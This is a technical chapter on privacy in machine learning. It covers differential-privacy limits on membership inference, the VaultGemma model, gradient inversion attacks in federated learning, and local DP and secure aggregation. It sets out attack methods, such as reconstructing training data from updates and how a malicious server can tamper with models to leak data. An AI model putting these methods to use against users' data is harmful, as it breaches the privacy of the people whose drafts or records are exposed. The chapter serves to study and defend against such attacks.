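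The resulting guarantee works very well against the generic outsider. It covers the finished model, and the service's answers are only further processing of that model, so additional queries do not weaken the guarantee. It also holds for any pair of datasets that differ in one example, so it applies even if the attacker knows every other post in the training data, and there is no need to guess what an outsider knows.

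### What ε means for membership inference

The definition of differential privacy translates directly into a limit on the attacker's success. Take one post, and let D be the training data with it and D′ the same data without it. However complicated the attack, it ends in a verdict of "member" or "not a member". Let S be the set of trained models that lead the attacker to say "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that verdict when the post was in the data, P(A(D) ∈ S), and the false-positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the post was not, P(A(D′) ∈ S). Putting both into the definition gives

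TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1% and δ is small enough to ignore. At ε = 1, they can identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 2 the limit is 7.4%. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. A slightly better bound comes from applying the definition to the verdict "not a member", with the roles of D and D′ exchanged:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε.

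For ε = 8 this gives 99.97%, so the guarantee would permit an almost perfect attack.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 29.8% |

The last column matters when members are rare. Suppose an outsider checks 100,000 posts, 100 of which were in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 1%, they wrongly flag 999 posts. At ε = 1 they can expect to correctly flag at most about three members, so a flag is practically worthless as evidence of membership. At ε = 8 they might flag all 100 members, but only one flag in eleven would be correct. To identify members with confidence, they need a much lower false-positive rate, and at such rates even ε = 8 offers some protection.

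The bound applies only to what depends on one protected unit, such as a single post. It doesn't prevent inferences from correlations that hold across the whole population, which was the objection Shokri and colleagues raised about inversion. If the same post occurs k times in the data and each copy counts as a separate unit, the guarantee for the post as a whole can weaken to kε.

### A language model trained this way

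*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with central DP from the start and released for anyone to download. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the formula above, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 7.4% of members, even with full access to the weights.

The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, several hundred words of English. A long document can fill many sequences, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, so the guarantee for a sequence that occurs seven times could be as weak as ε = 14, which permits a near-perfect attack. A per-sequence guarantee also gives little protection to someone who appears on hundreds of web pages.

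The model performs noticeably worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may be due to that model's other improvements, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe. The large drop on trivia is to be expected, however, because limiting the influence of each sequence restricts learning of facts that occur in only a few documents, much as it does private details.

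Noise also increases the computation needed for training. The server adds the noise to an average, so larger batches dilute it, and each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. To test for memorised text, the researchers gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples. It never produced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested did so at a detectable rate.

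An option that takes less computation is to use differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model, the further training that adapts it to a task. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee doesn't cover what the model memorised before fine-tuning. In the warning app, this approach wouldn't protect the data entities.

### How leakage grows with access

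The bound is a worst case, and developers often hope that real attackers learn far less than it allows. Nasr and colleagues recount an argument that a language model might be safe in practice at ε = 100,000, a value with no theoretical meaning. They audited the training procedure, attacking it under controlled conditions to test how much of the permitted leakage an attacker can obtain.

In the audit, one algorithm constructs two datasets that differ in a single example. The researchers train a model on one of them, and a second algorithm guesses which. Over many runs, the guesses yield a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, and rearranging the bound gives the smallest ε consistent with them:

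ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

For example, if an attacker achieved a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 1%, ε would have to be at least 1.6 (ignoring δ and the statistical uncertainty of a finite number of runs).

Nasr and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with a proven guarantee of ε = 2 and gave their attackers increasing powers. The weakest could only query the finished model. Others could read its parameters or see every intermediate version, and the strongest could also insert their own gradients during training. With all these powers, the measured leakage matched the proven limit of 2, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for this procedure without assuming a weaker attacker. In the most realistic setting, the measured leakage was much lower. Seeing all the intermediate models was only slightly more useful than seeing the last one.

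If a service only answers queries, the real leakage is probably well below what ε permits. Developers should be careful about relying on this difference, because an audit only measures leakage from known attacks, and a better attack might extract more.

The warning app is also not such a service once it uses federated learning. A user whose phone takes part in training receives intermediate models and sends back updates, and Nasr and colleagues note that participants in federated learning can choose the gradients they contribute. This user counts as an outsider in the generic threat model but has powers closer to those of the strongest attacker in the audit, for whom the proven ε did not overstate the privacy loss.

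Central DP still requires trusting the server, which in ordinary centralised training computes each gradient from the raw post. A provider could truthfully advertise a model with ε = 1 while its employees read every post in the training data.

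## Insiders who see model updates, prompts and logs

In federated learning, the server no longer receives the posts, but the phones still send it updates computed from them. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide these updates from the server, because the server decrypts them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, give this as a reason why insiders are usually stronger than outsiders, since secure channels and identity checks keep out eavesdroppers but don't limit what the server sees. How much the server can learn depends on how much of a post can be recovered from an update, and in the simplest case the whole post can be.

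### Recovering an example from one layer

Consider a single linear unit, which multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds a bias b and outputs z = w·x + b. To train it, the phone computes an error e, the rate at which the loss L changes with z. The chain rule then gives the two gradients that the phone sends:

∂L/∂w = e · x and ∂L/∂b = e.

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input, as long as the error isn't zero.

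Suppose a toy version of the warning app describes each draft by how often it contains the words "doctor" and "pain". A draft that contains "doctor" three times and "pain" five times has the input (3, 5). If the error is 0.2, the phone sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. The server recovers the exact word counts by computing 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 1.0/0.2 = 5. The same method works if the phone sends its changed weights after one training step instead of gradients, because the learning rate scales both changes and cancels in the division.

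The trick fails when a phone combines several drafts. If the phone adds a second draft with input (1, 2) and error 0.3, the weight gradients sum to (0.9, 1.6) and the bias gradients to 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (1.8, 3.2), a blend that matches neither draft. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with photographs, where the server gets two pictures laid over each other.

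A real layer has many units, though, and with the common ReLU activation function each unit responds only to some inputs. When only one example activates a unit, the division returns that example intact. *SPEAR++* (2025) also attacks the blends, by splitting data into sparse combinations of unknown parts. These methods recover the layer's input, which is the raw data only if the layer is the first in the network.

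For text, a gradient combined over several drafts can still reveal which words the phone's owner used. A word that occurs in none of the drafts has a count of zero, so its weight gradient is also zero. The server can therefore identify the words used from the nonzero entries, except for any word whose errors happen to cancel. The same is true of a language model that looks up each word in a table, if training changes only the rows for words that occur. The server may learn that the owner wrote "chemotherapy" without knowing which draft contained it.

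### Searching for data that fits the update

Deeper networks rarely allow a simple division, so the attacker searches for data that would have produced the update. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this method, called gradient inversion, to a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han. It works like this:

1. The server infers the labels of the training examples, which it can often read off the gradient of the last layer.
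2. It creates a dummy input, usually random noise.
3. It runs the dummy input through the model it sent to the phone and computes the resulting gradient.
4. It compares this gradient with the one the phone sent, and adjusts the dummy input to bring the two closer.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, often thousands of times.

In symbols, the server looks for the input x′ that minimises

D(∇L(x′), g) + λR(x′),

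where g is the phone's gradient, D measures the distance between two gradients and R penalises implausible data. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues improved the attack by comparing the directions of the gradients and by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This let them reconstruct larger images from deeper networks. Most later attacks use the same objective and differ in what else they assume the server knows or can do.

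### What a malicious server gains

A curious server can only analyze the update a phone sends, which combines information from its training data, but a malicious server can choose the model the phone trains so that the data is easy to recover from the update.

It can do this in two ways. It can add a layer in which each unit responds to a narrow range of inputs, such as images of a certain brightness, so that most examples activate their own unit and the simple division works again. Or it can alter the weights so that part of the gradient comes almost entirely from one example, as it would in a batch of one. In tests by Guo and colleagues, an attack of the first kind recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when the phone combined all 64 in one batch. Larger images and longer training gave no protection. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey that sorts these attacks by threat model, adds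 that malicious servers and participants can often get around secure aggregation too.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute described below set this attacker aside, arguing that participants would notice a strange layer or wildly altered weights. That is plausible for a hospital with its own engineers, but a phone owner never looks at the model, and the software that could be used to check it comes from the provider. Such changes may therefore go unnoticed unless someone independent inspects what the server sends out.

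### How serious is the threat from a curious server?

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information through the model weights, and the project went no further. Swedish policy has since become more favorable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

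The early results that made the attack seem so damaging came from limited settings. Zhu and colleagues' attack handled at most eight small images, on a small network, in the first round of training, with starting weights drawn from an unusually wide range. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed large photographs one at a time. A 2021 attack on batches of up to 48 photographs needed the batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages that some networks compute over the examples they are training on. Liu and colleagues described the threat more broadly in 2022, writing that an attacker with a small part of a user's model could "easily reconstruct" images pixel by pixel and texts word by word.

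Other attacks rely on an image generator trained on similar data. Guo and colleagues tested one of these by replacing the phone's gradient with random noise. The attack still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, so the gradient had added little to what the generator and the label supplied.

*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranks the assumptions behind published attacks by how easily a server could meet them. The last column of the table applies this ranking to the warning app.

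| What the attack needs | Would an ordinary server have it, according to Du and colleagues? | Would the warning app's provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The update, the model, and the number and size of the examples | Yes | Yes |
| General regularities, such as neighbouring pixels being similar | Yes | Yes, for language |
| Data resembling the participant's | Sometimes, from public datasets | Yes, the posts that trained the original model |
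| The participant's training settings | Usually not | Yes, because the server sends out the training program |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | Only if participants upload them | Only if the phones upload them |
| Freedom to tamper with the model | Unrealistic, because participants would notice | Yes, if the provider is malicious |

Two assumptions that are strong in general are easy to meet here. A designer should check the list against the actual system before dismissing an attack as unrealistic.

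#### The sceptical evidence

Phones usually take several training steps before sending an update, and the server receives only the total change, which makes the training data harder to reconstruct. Du and colleagues found that with batches of four or eight tiny images, reconstructions became unrecognisable after two to four local steps. Splitting the data into small batches had a similar effect, even when the attacker knew the settings. The attacks worked mainly early in training, and against one network they had stopped revealing anything by about round 15 of 100. A reconstruction could also look right but lack important details, such as one that showed the outline of a clock but not the time.

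Larger batches and higher resolutions make the search harder because they add unknowns. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but poorly beyond those limits.

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage, with one image per update, one local step and known labels. Of five modern image classifiers at their normal resolution, only one leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. The attack recovered nothing from three object detectors trained in the usual manner. Small design choices had large effects. For example, of two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, that differed only in where normalisation was placed, the attack succeeded only on the one with normalisation before each convolution instead of after.

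The researchers acknowledge that they tried each setting on only one target image and excluded attackers who have a generator trained on similar data. They warn that common medical-imaging systems, which use small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the systems they could break.

#### The opposing evidence

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. Their attack, FedLeak, needs neither a generator nor batch-normalisation statistics. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values and damps steps that would overshoot. They surveyed federated systems to choose realistic settings, then attacked a network trained on batches of 16 microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The table gives the similarity between reconstructions and originals as a peak signal-to-noise ratio.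 Higher values mean closer matches, and anything below about 10 is useless to an attacker.

| Local steps | FedLeak | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.40 | 11.33 |
| 2 | 16.74 | 10.98 |
| 4 | 15.57 | 10.88 |
| 8 | 14.34 | 10.74 |
| 12 | 13.55 | 10.43 |

Twelve steps correspond to one pass over each participant's 200 images. At that setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions strongly overlapped in content with the originals, compared with 0.35% for the earlier attack. An attack took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

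A strong overlap between two pictures of tissue is probably easier to achieve than recognising a patient, but the earlier attack almost never achieved it. FedLeak became ineffective once the server saw only the sum of three participants' updates, as it would under secure aggregation.

#### Why the two sides disagree

The disagreement is partly about which settings are realistic. Fan and colleagues found that one local step and one pass over the local data were the two most common settings. Du and colleagues expect participants to hold thousands of examples, which would mean far more than twelve steps. The warning app could fit either description. If someone has written only one draft since the last round, the server receives an update from a single example, which is the best case for an attacker.

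The deeper disagreement is about whether the update contains enough information to reconstruct the training images. Fan and colleagues compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. In one of their examples, a network for handwritten digits has about 4.9 million parameters, each supplying one equation, and a batch of 64 digits has 50,176 pixels, each an unknown. With almost a hundred equations for every unknown, the true images are very likely the only solution. If so, a failed attack means only that the search stopped too early.

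Valadi and colleagues think that in modern networks many different inputs produce nearly the same gradient. To test this, they started the attack from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. On three of the five classifiers, the result was only as good as the starting point, so the gradient was not guiding the search towards the true image. They say this supports their view but does not prove it.

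Both could be right, since a solution can be unique in theory and still be practically impossible to find. In one of their own experiments, with an object detector in an unusual training mode, the quantity being minimised varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between pure noise and the true image. The attack failed at ordinary numerical precision but recovered a faint picture at double precision. A developer who had tested only at ordinary precision would have concluded that the system was safe.

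The evidence on network size also conflicts. Guo and colleagues found larger networks so much harder to attack that a single image on ResNet-50 was safer than 64 images on ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues found that larger networks leaked more. A larger network gives the attacker more equations but also makes the search harder, so which effect is stronger may depend on how good the search is. Relying on a large model as a defence would be unwise.

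With the attacks known today, a curious server is unlikely to reconstruct detailed photographs from a modern network trained with many local steps on large batches. FedLeak shows how much a better search can improve these attacks.

#### Text and tables

Most of this evidence concerns images, while the warning app handles text. Du and colleagues regard gradient inversion as a limited threat to language models. Large models train on very large batches, up to 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, and participants often send changes to only a small part of the model. Sending less does not fully protect images. Guo and colleagues could still reconstruct small images, though not large ones, when participants fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters.

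Success is also hard to define for attacks that reconstruct text. Du and colleagues give the example of "The cat is on the mat" reconstructed as "The cat is on the hat", which differs by only one letter but gets the fact wrong. A garbled reconstruction can still reveal the sensitive information if it preserves a name and a diagnosis.

These attacks are a concern for the warning app because its model is a small text classifier, the kind of language model on which researchers have mostly demonstrated them, and each phone trains on a few short drafts. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists language models among the areas to which the attacks have since spread.

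In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute that tables of numbers, like the patient records in the Swedish pilot, are safer than images, and they present an attack that verifies its own reconstructions. Attackers previously could not know when they had reconstructed a table correctly, because nobody can tell by looking whether a row of blood values is right, the way anyone can see whether a face is plausible.

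### Server against participant, over many rounds

An attacker who can't reconstruct a training example may still be able to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The server has an advantage here because it sees more than a participant does. In four-participant experiments by Nasr and colleagues, a curious server reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a curious participant. Even when the participant guesses correctly, they don't learn whose image it was.

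Model updates can reveal whether an example was in the training data. As the linear unit illustrates, the gradient is proportional to the error, and a model makes smaller errors on examples it has already learned. An attacker with a candidate image can compute its gradient on each version of the model and see how much the gradient shrinks.

Over many rounds, the server collects such observations about each participant repeatedly. If a phone trains on the same drafts in two rounds, the server gets two sets of equations for the same unknowns. *The Federation Strikes Back* lists this repeated observation among the server's unique advantages, along with its control over what participants see of the shared model. Cartmell and Williams (2026) also warn in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* that attackers can accumulate information across rounds.

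How much the extra rounds help an attacker probably depends on the attack. Reconstruction works best early, when errors are large and gradients differ clearly between examples. Membership inference should improve later, once the model has fitted its training data. A defence that covers only the first rounds, or a test that examines a single update, would therefore miss part of the risk. Valadi and colleagues list correlations across rounds among the subtler leaks that researchers have not yet measured.

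A curious participant can see more in a small group. *The Federation Strikes Back* says a typical round between hospitals or companies has five to ten participants, each of whom takes part in nearly every round.

### Prompts, files and logs

All these attacks try to recover data that the provider doesn't have. A provider that runs a model on its own servers needs no attack to get users' data, because users send it in their prompts and an ordinary model has to read a prompt to answer it.

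Zhou and colleagues describe the provider of a commercial language model as an adversary who can see all prompts, outputs and the service's configuration. The data at risk includes uploaded files and earlier conversations. The provider can't see anything that stays on the customer's own machines.

Organisations other than the provider can often read the prompt too. A company that builds an app on someone else's model assembles the full prompt, which may combine the user's words with retrieved documents, stored memories and the results of other tools. The request may then pass through a reseller or a gateway on its way to the model. If the warning app worked this way, a draft about an illness could reach three or four organisations in readable form, and each might keep a log. In the generic threat model, these organisations all belong to the AI service chain.

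Logs keep data exposed for as long as they are stored. A gradient inversion attack has to succeed against a particular update, but anyone who gains access to a log can read everything in it, including drafts that users deleted from their phones years ago. The log also links each draft to an account, a time and a category, which can reveal patterns across drafts, such as four cancelled "medical" posts in one week.

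Some services keep no text and store only embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The warning app might use them to find earlier drafts that resemble a new one. An insider can turn embeddings back into text, even though they look meaningless. The insider runs the embedding model on as many sentences as they like and trains a second model to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding. They can then improve a guess by embedding it and revising it to bring the result closer to the stored list, much as in gradient inversion. Short texts should be the easiest to recover, because a list of fixed length can hold less of the detail in a long text. Designers should protect a database of embeddings as well as they protect the drafts themselves.

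Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for language-model services and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. Customers can still remove names before sending a prompt, or pay for a private deployment, where the model runs in an environment they control or audit. For the warning app, the simplest protection is to run the model on the phone.

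## Keeping individual updates from the server

If the warning app's model runs on the phone, the provider never receives the drafts that people check with it. But a phone that helps train the model still has to send an update, and a curious server may be able to infer information about the drafts from it. The phone can add noise to the update first, or a group of phones can use cryptography so that the server sees only the total of their updates. Noise makes the model less accurate, and the total can still leak information, so some designs combine noise with cryptography.

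### Local differential privacy

The simplest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people might not answer honestly. Suppose the provider wants to know what share of 10,000 users have drafted a post about their own illness. Each phone holds the true answer, yes or no. It sends that answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability 1 − p, where

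p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, p is 73.1%, so about 27% of the phones send a false answer, and a "yes" from any one phone is only weak evidence that its true answer is yes.

This satisfies local DP as defined by Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*. If M is the program that adds the randomness, then for any two inputs x and x′ that a person might have, and any set S of messages,

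P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

In randomised response, each phone sends its true yes-or-no answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. A phone whose true answer is yes is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely to send "yes" as one whose true answer is no. Here that ratio equals e^ε, the maximum that ε-local differential privacy allows. An attacker who sees one message and guesses between two equally likely inputs will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time, or about 27% at ε = 1. The guarantee covers each message as it leaves the phone, so it holds against the server and anyone who later breaks into it.

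The provider can still estimate the overall share, because it knows how often phones send false answers. If the true share is π, the expected share of "yes" messages is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1).

Solving for π gives the estimate (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). For example, if 36.1% of the phones send "yes", the provider estimates that the true share is about 20%.

#### The price of local noise

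Once the true answers are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the random flips. Each message has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n messages has variance p(1 − p)/n. The estimate divides that average by 2p − 1, so its standard error is

SE(local) = √(p(1 − p)) / ((2p − 1)√n) = e^(ε/2) / ((e^ε − 1)√n).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 1, this is 0.443 / (0.462 × 100) = 0.0096, or 0.96 percentage points.

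Under central DP, a trusted server counts the true answers and adds noise once. One person can change the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough, and such noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Dividing by n turns the count into a share:

SE(central) = √2 / (εn).

For the same 10,000 people this is 0.00014, or 0.014 percentage points. The local error is 68 times as large.

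The local error equals the central error multiplied by √n and by a factor that depends only on ε (0.68 at ε = 1). The √n arises because the local total contains n independent noise terms, whose combined standard deviation grows with √n, while the central total contains only one, however many people take part. Under local privacy, the provider would need answers from 46 million people to match the accuracy of the central result.

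This comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of local DP. If the 10,000 users are a random sample of a larger population, the sampling error can be as much as 0.5 points, and local noise raises the total error to at most 1.08 points. With 100 million phones, local noise contributes less than 0.01 points. For simple counts over huge populations, the added error is often acceptable.

Training a model is much harder, because an update contains thousands or millions of numbers. Bhowmick and colleagues cite results showing that in the worst case, local DP multiplies the number of people needed by on the order of d / min(ε, ε²), where d is the number of parameters. The noise must hide the difference between any two possible updates, including very unusual ones, even if nearly all real updates are alike. They also describe ε as roughly a limit on how many bits each person can communicate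 about their data, so ε = 1 is too little for a large update.

In a simulation, a small classifier with d = 500 parameters and 100,000 training examples was essentially no better than guessing until ε reached about d/8, or roughly 62. At that ε, however, the privacy definition allows an attacker to tell any two inputs apart almost without error.

### Relaxed local privacy

Bhowmick and colleagues at Apple and Stanford wanted to make such large values of ε defensible, so they changed the attacker. They assumed a curious onlooker, such as an employee of the company training the model, who can see every update but knows little about any particular person beforehand. The onlooker wants to reconstruct someone's data, and the phone only has to prevent that.

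The main result follows from Bayes' rule. If the onlooker's chance of guessing the data closely enough without seeing the update is p₀, the chance after seeing it is at most e^ε · p₀. Suppose an employee has a one in a trillion chance of guessing a draft. At ε = 10, seeing the update raises this to at most one in 45 million. At ε = 20 the limit is about one in 2,000, and at ε = 30 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the chance.

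Yet the experiments used values of ε from 50 to 10,000. The justification is that a lucky guess becomes exponentially less likely as the data gets more complicated. Suppose the target is a list of k numbers and the attacker knows nothing about its pattern. The chance that a guess has a correlation of at least a with the truth is then no more than about e^(−ka²/2), for a up to 0.7. With k = 10,000 and a = 0.5 this is e^(−1250), so even with ε = 500 the attacker's chance is at most e^(−750).

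Real writing is far more predictable than that, so for text, Bhowmick and colleagues recommend that phones take part only once they hold enough messages, that the messages be varied, and that ε be no more than a small fraction of the number of messages. In their tests on images and next-word prediction, models trained with the larger values of ε were nearly as accurate as ordinary models. The server also added central noise, with ε between about 1.8 and 3, because the researchers thought only a small ε would protect effectively against a well-informed outsider.

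#### If the attacker knows more

The warning app's provider doesn't fit the description of an uninformed onlooker well, because it has the posts that trained the original model and may have old logs or backups. An employee who suspects that a user wrote one of two particular drafts starts with a 50% chance of being right, and at ε = 50 the update can reveal which one it was without the employee having to reconstruct anything. The update can also reveal a simple fact, such as whether someone has diabetes, which anyone can guess correctly fairly often. Protection against membership inference is lost too, because an attacker attempting it already has the record.

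What the employee learns from one update also becomes their prior knowledge for the next, so if a phone uses the same drafts in ten rounds at ε = 50, the overall limit is e^500 · p₀.

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs training images from updates that participants have already clipped and noised. The attacker runs the server, designs the model and knows all its parameters. The attacker tries to recover the main subject of each image rather than the background, and to leave the model's accuracy unchanged to avoid suspicion. Under pure ε-DP, no such attack can exceed the e^ε · p₀ limit. With a small ε and an attacker who has no prior knowledge, it would almost always fail, so a locally private system with a large ε needs testing against attackers who have some.

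### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the individual updates to train a model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that gives the server only that sum.

Suppose three phones, A, B and C, hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the first phone adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

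| Phone | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 10 + 3 | 17 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| C | 9 | − 3 − 6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The server receives 17, 3 and 0. Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the messages add up to 20, the true total. The server can't work out the individual numbers because many other combinations could have produced the same messages. For instance, phones holding 0, 0 and 20 would have sent them if the masks had been 12, 5 and 15.

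Masking hides the numbers perfectly only if the phones pick masks uniformly from a fixed range and let results wrap around at its end, as hours do on a clock. The phones must first convert their updates to whole numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, masking gives an exact total and hides the inputs completely, whereas the noise used in differential privacy distorts the result and still leaks a little.

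A real update needs one mask for every parameter, and exchanging millions of random numbers with every other phone would be far too slow. Instead, each pair of phones agrees on a short secret key, using public keys that the server passes along, and both phones expand the secret key into the same list of masks.

#### When phones drop out

Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out before sending its message, the server computes 17 + 3 = 20, but the values of A and B add up to only 11. The remaining 9 comes from the two masks that A and B share with C, which no longer cancel.

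To fix this, each phone splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to every other phone. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining phones send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key and removes C's masks.

But C may only have been slow. If its message of 0 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks 3 and 6, the server can compute 0 + 3 + 6 = 9, C's private number. A dishonest server could also pretend that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add a second, personal mask and split the secret behind it into shares as well. The other phones reveal shares of a phone's key if it drops out, or shares of its personal mask if it stays. An honest phone never reveals both kinds of share for the same phone, so a late message remains masked.

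Dropouts make the protocol much slower. In a test with 1,000 simulated phones and updates of 100,000 numbers, the server needed 4.9 seconds when every phone finished and almost seven minutes when 30% dropped out. The phones needed 1.7 seconds. For large updates, the protocol added a modest amount of data. With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each phone sent and received a total of 1.73 times the size of the unprotected update. Later protocols save work by reusing one set-up over many rounds and letting a small committee of phones help remove the masks, though an attacker then needs to corrupt fewer phones.

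#### Collusion

If B and C tell the server their numbers, it can subtract 7 and 9 from 20 to get A's 4. No protocol that reveals an exact total can prevent this, so the total must include enough phones that aren't colluding.

The threshold t matters here. Suppose n phones take part and n_c of them collude with the server. The server tells some honest phones that C has dropped out and others that C is still there, hoping to collect t shares of C's key and t of its personal mask. Each honest phone supplies one share and each colluding phone supplies two, which makes n + n_c shares in all. The attack needs 2t, so it fails if

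2t > n + n_c.

For 1,000 phones, this gives the following:

| Possible attacker | Threshold t | Dropouts the protocol can survive | Fewest honest phones in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server alone | 501 | 499 | 501 |
| The server and up to 333 phones | 667 | 333 | 334 |

Phones that collude without the server learn nothing about the others from the protocol, whatever the threshold. (They still receive the trained model.)

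#### What a malicious server can do

A malicious server could invent the other participants. In a supposed group of 1,000 phones, only one might be real, with the server simulating the other 999 and collecting all of the real phone's key shares. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues assume that an independent registry verifies each phone's identity. If the provider runs the registry, users must again trust the provider. The server could also send phones different lists of which phones have dropped out, so the version for malicious servers adds a round in which phones sign the list and check that enough others have signed the same one.

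Other manipulations happen outside the protocol, so they work even when secure aggregation runs as designed. The server chooses the model that each phone trains, and the protocol doesn't check whether every phone received the same one. If the server arranges for all but one of the updates to be predictable, it can subtract those from the total to get the remaining update. The server can also choose which phones take part. If it sends the same model first to A, B and C and then to only A and B, and the phones train in the same way each time, the totals are 20 and 11, and the difference is C's update, 9. Phones could defend themselves by comparing the models they receive and refusing to train the same one twice, but that requires software the provider doesn't control.

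#### What the exact total reveals

The server can learn something even from a correctly computed total. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model, where the server may learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word but not who. This gives little protection if the word is the name of a village with only one user, because the server could guess who typed it.

Large groups help a great deal. FedLeak, the strongest of the image reconstruction attacks described earlier, failed even when the server saw the sum of only three updates. But a sum over many people is still an exact function of their data, and the protocol doesn't limit what someone can infer from it, so a formal limit requires adding noise.

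### Splitting the noise and shuffling the messages

Ren and colleagues use the term distributed DP for methods that aim for the accuracy of central DP without a trusted server. There are two main kinds, one built on secure aggregation and the other on shuffling.

In the first, every phone adds a small share of the noise before masking its number. In the survey of 10,000 users, central DP needed noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 people. The phones can jointly produce the same noise if each adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.014. Without the mask, such a share would hide nothing, because a phone with the answer "yes" might send 1.01. But the masks hide the individual messages, so the server sees only the total, which contains the full amount of noise. The error is again 0.014 percentage points.

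The users no longer have to trust the server to add noise, but they have to trust one another. If phones drop out, their noise is missing from the total, and phones that collude with the server can reveal their noise, which the server can then subtract. To allow for this, a designer can make each phone's share of the noise large enough that any two-thirds of the phones supply the full amount. If all the phones then cooperate, the error is 22% larger than necessary.

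In the second method, phones send lightly randomised messages to a shuffler, a separate service that removes the senders' identities, mixes the messages and passes them on. Suppose each phone in the survey sends a false answer 0.5% of the time. Before shuffling, this is weak local DP, with ε = ln(0.995/0.005) = 5.3, and a server that could link messages to phones would have the true answer from nearly every one. After shuffling, the server can tell only how many answers are "yes", and about 50 of the 10,000 answers are false.

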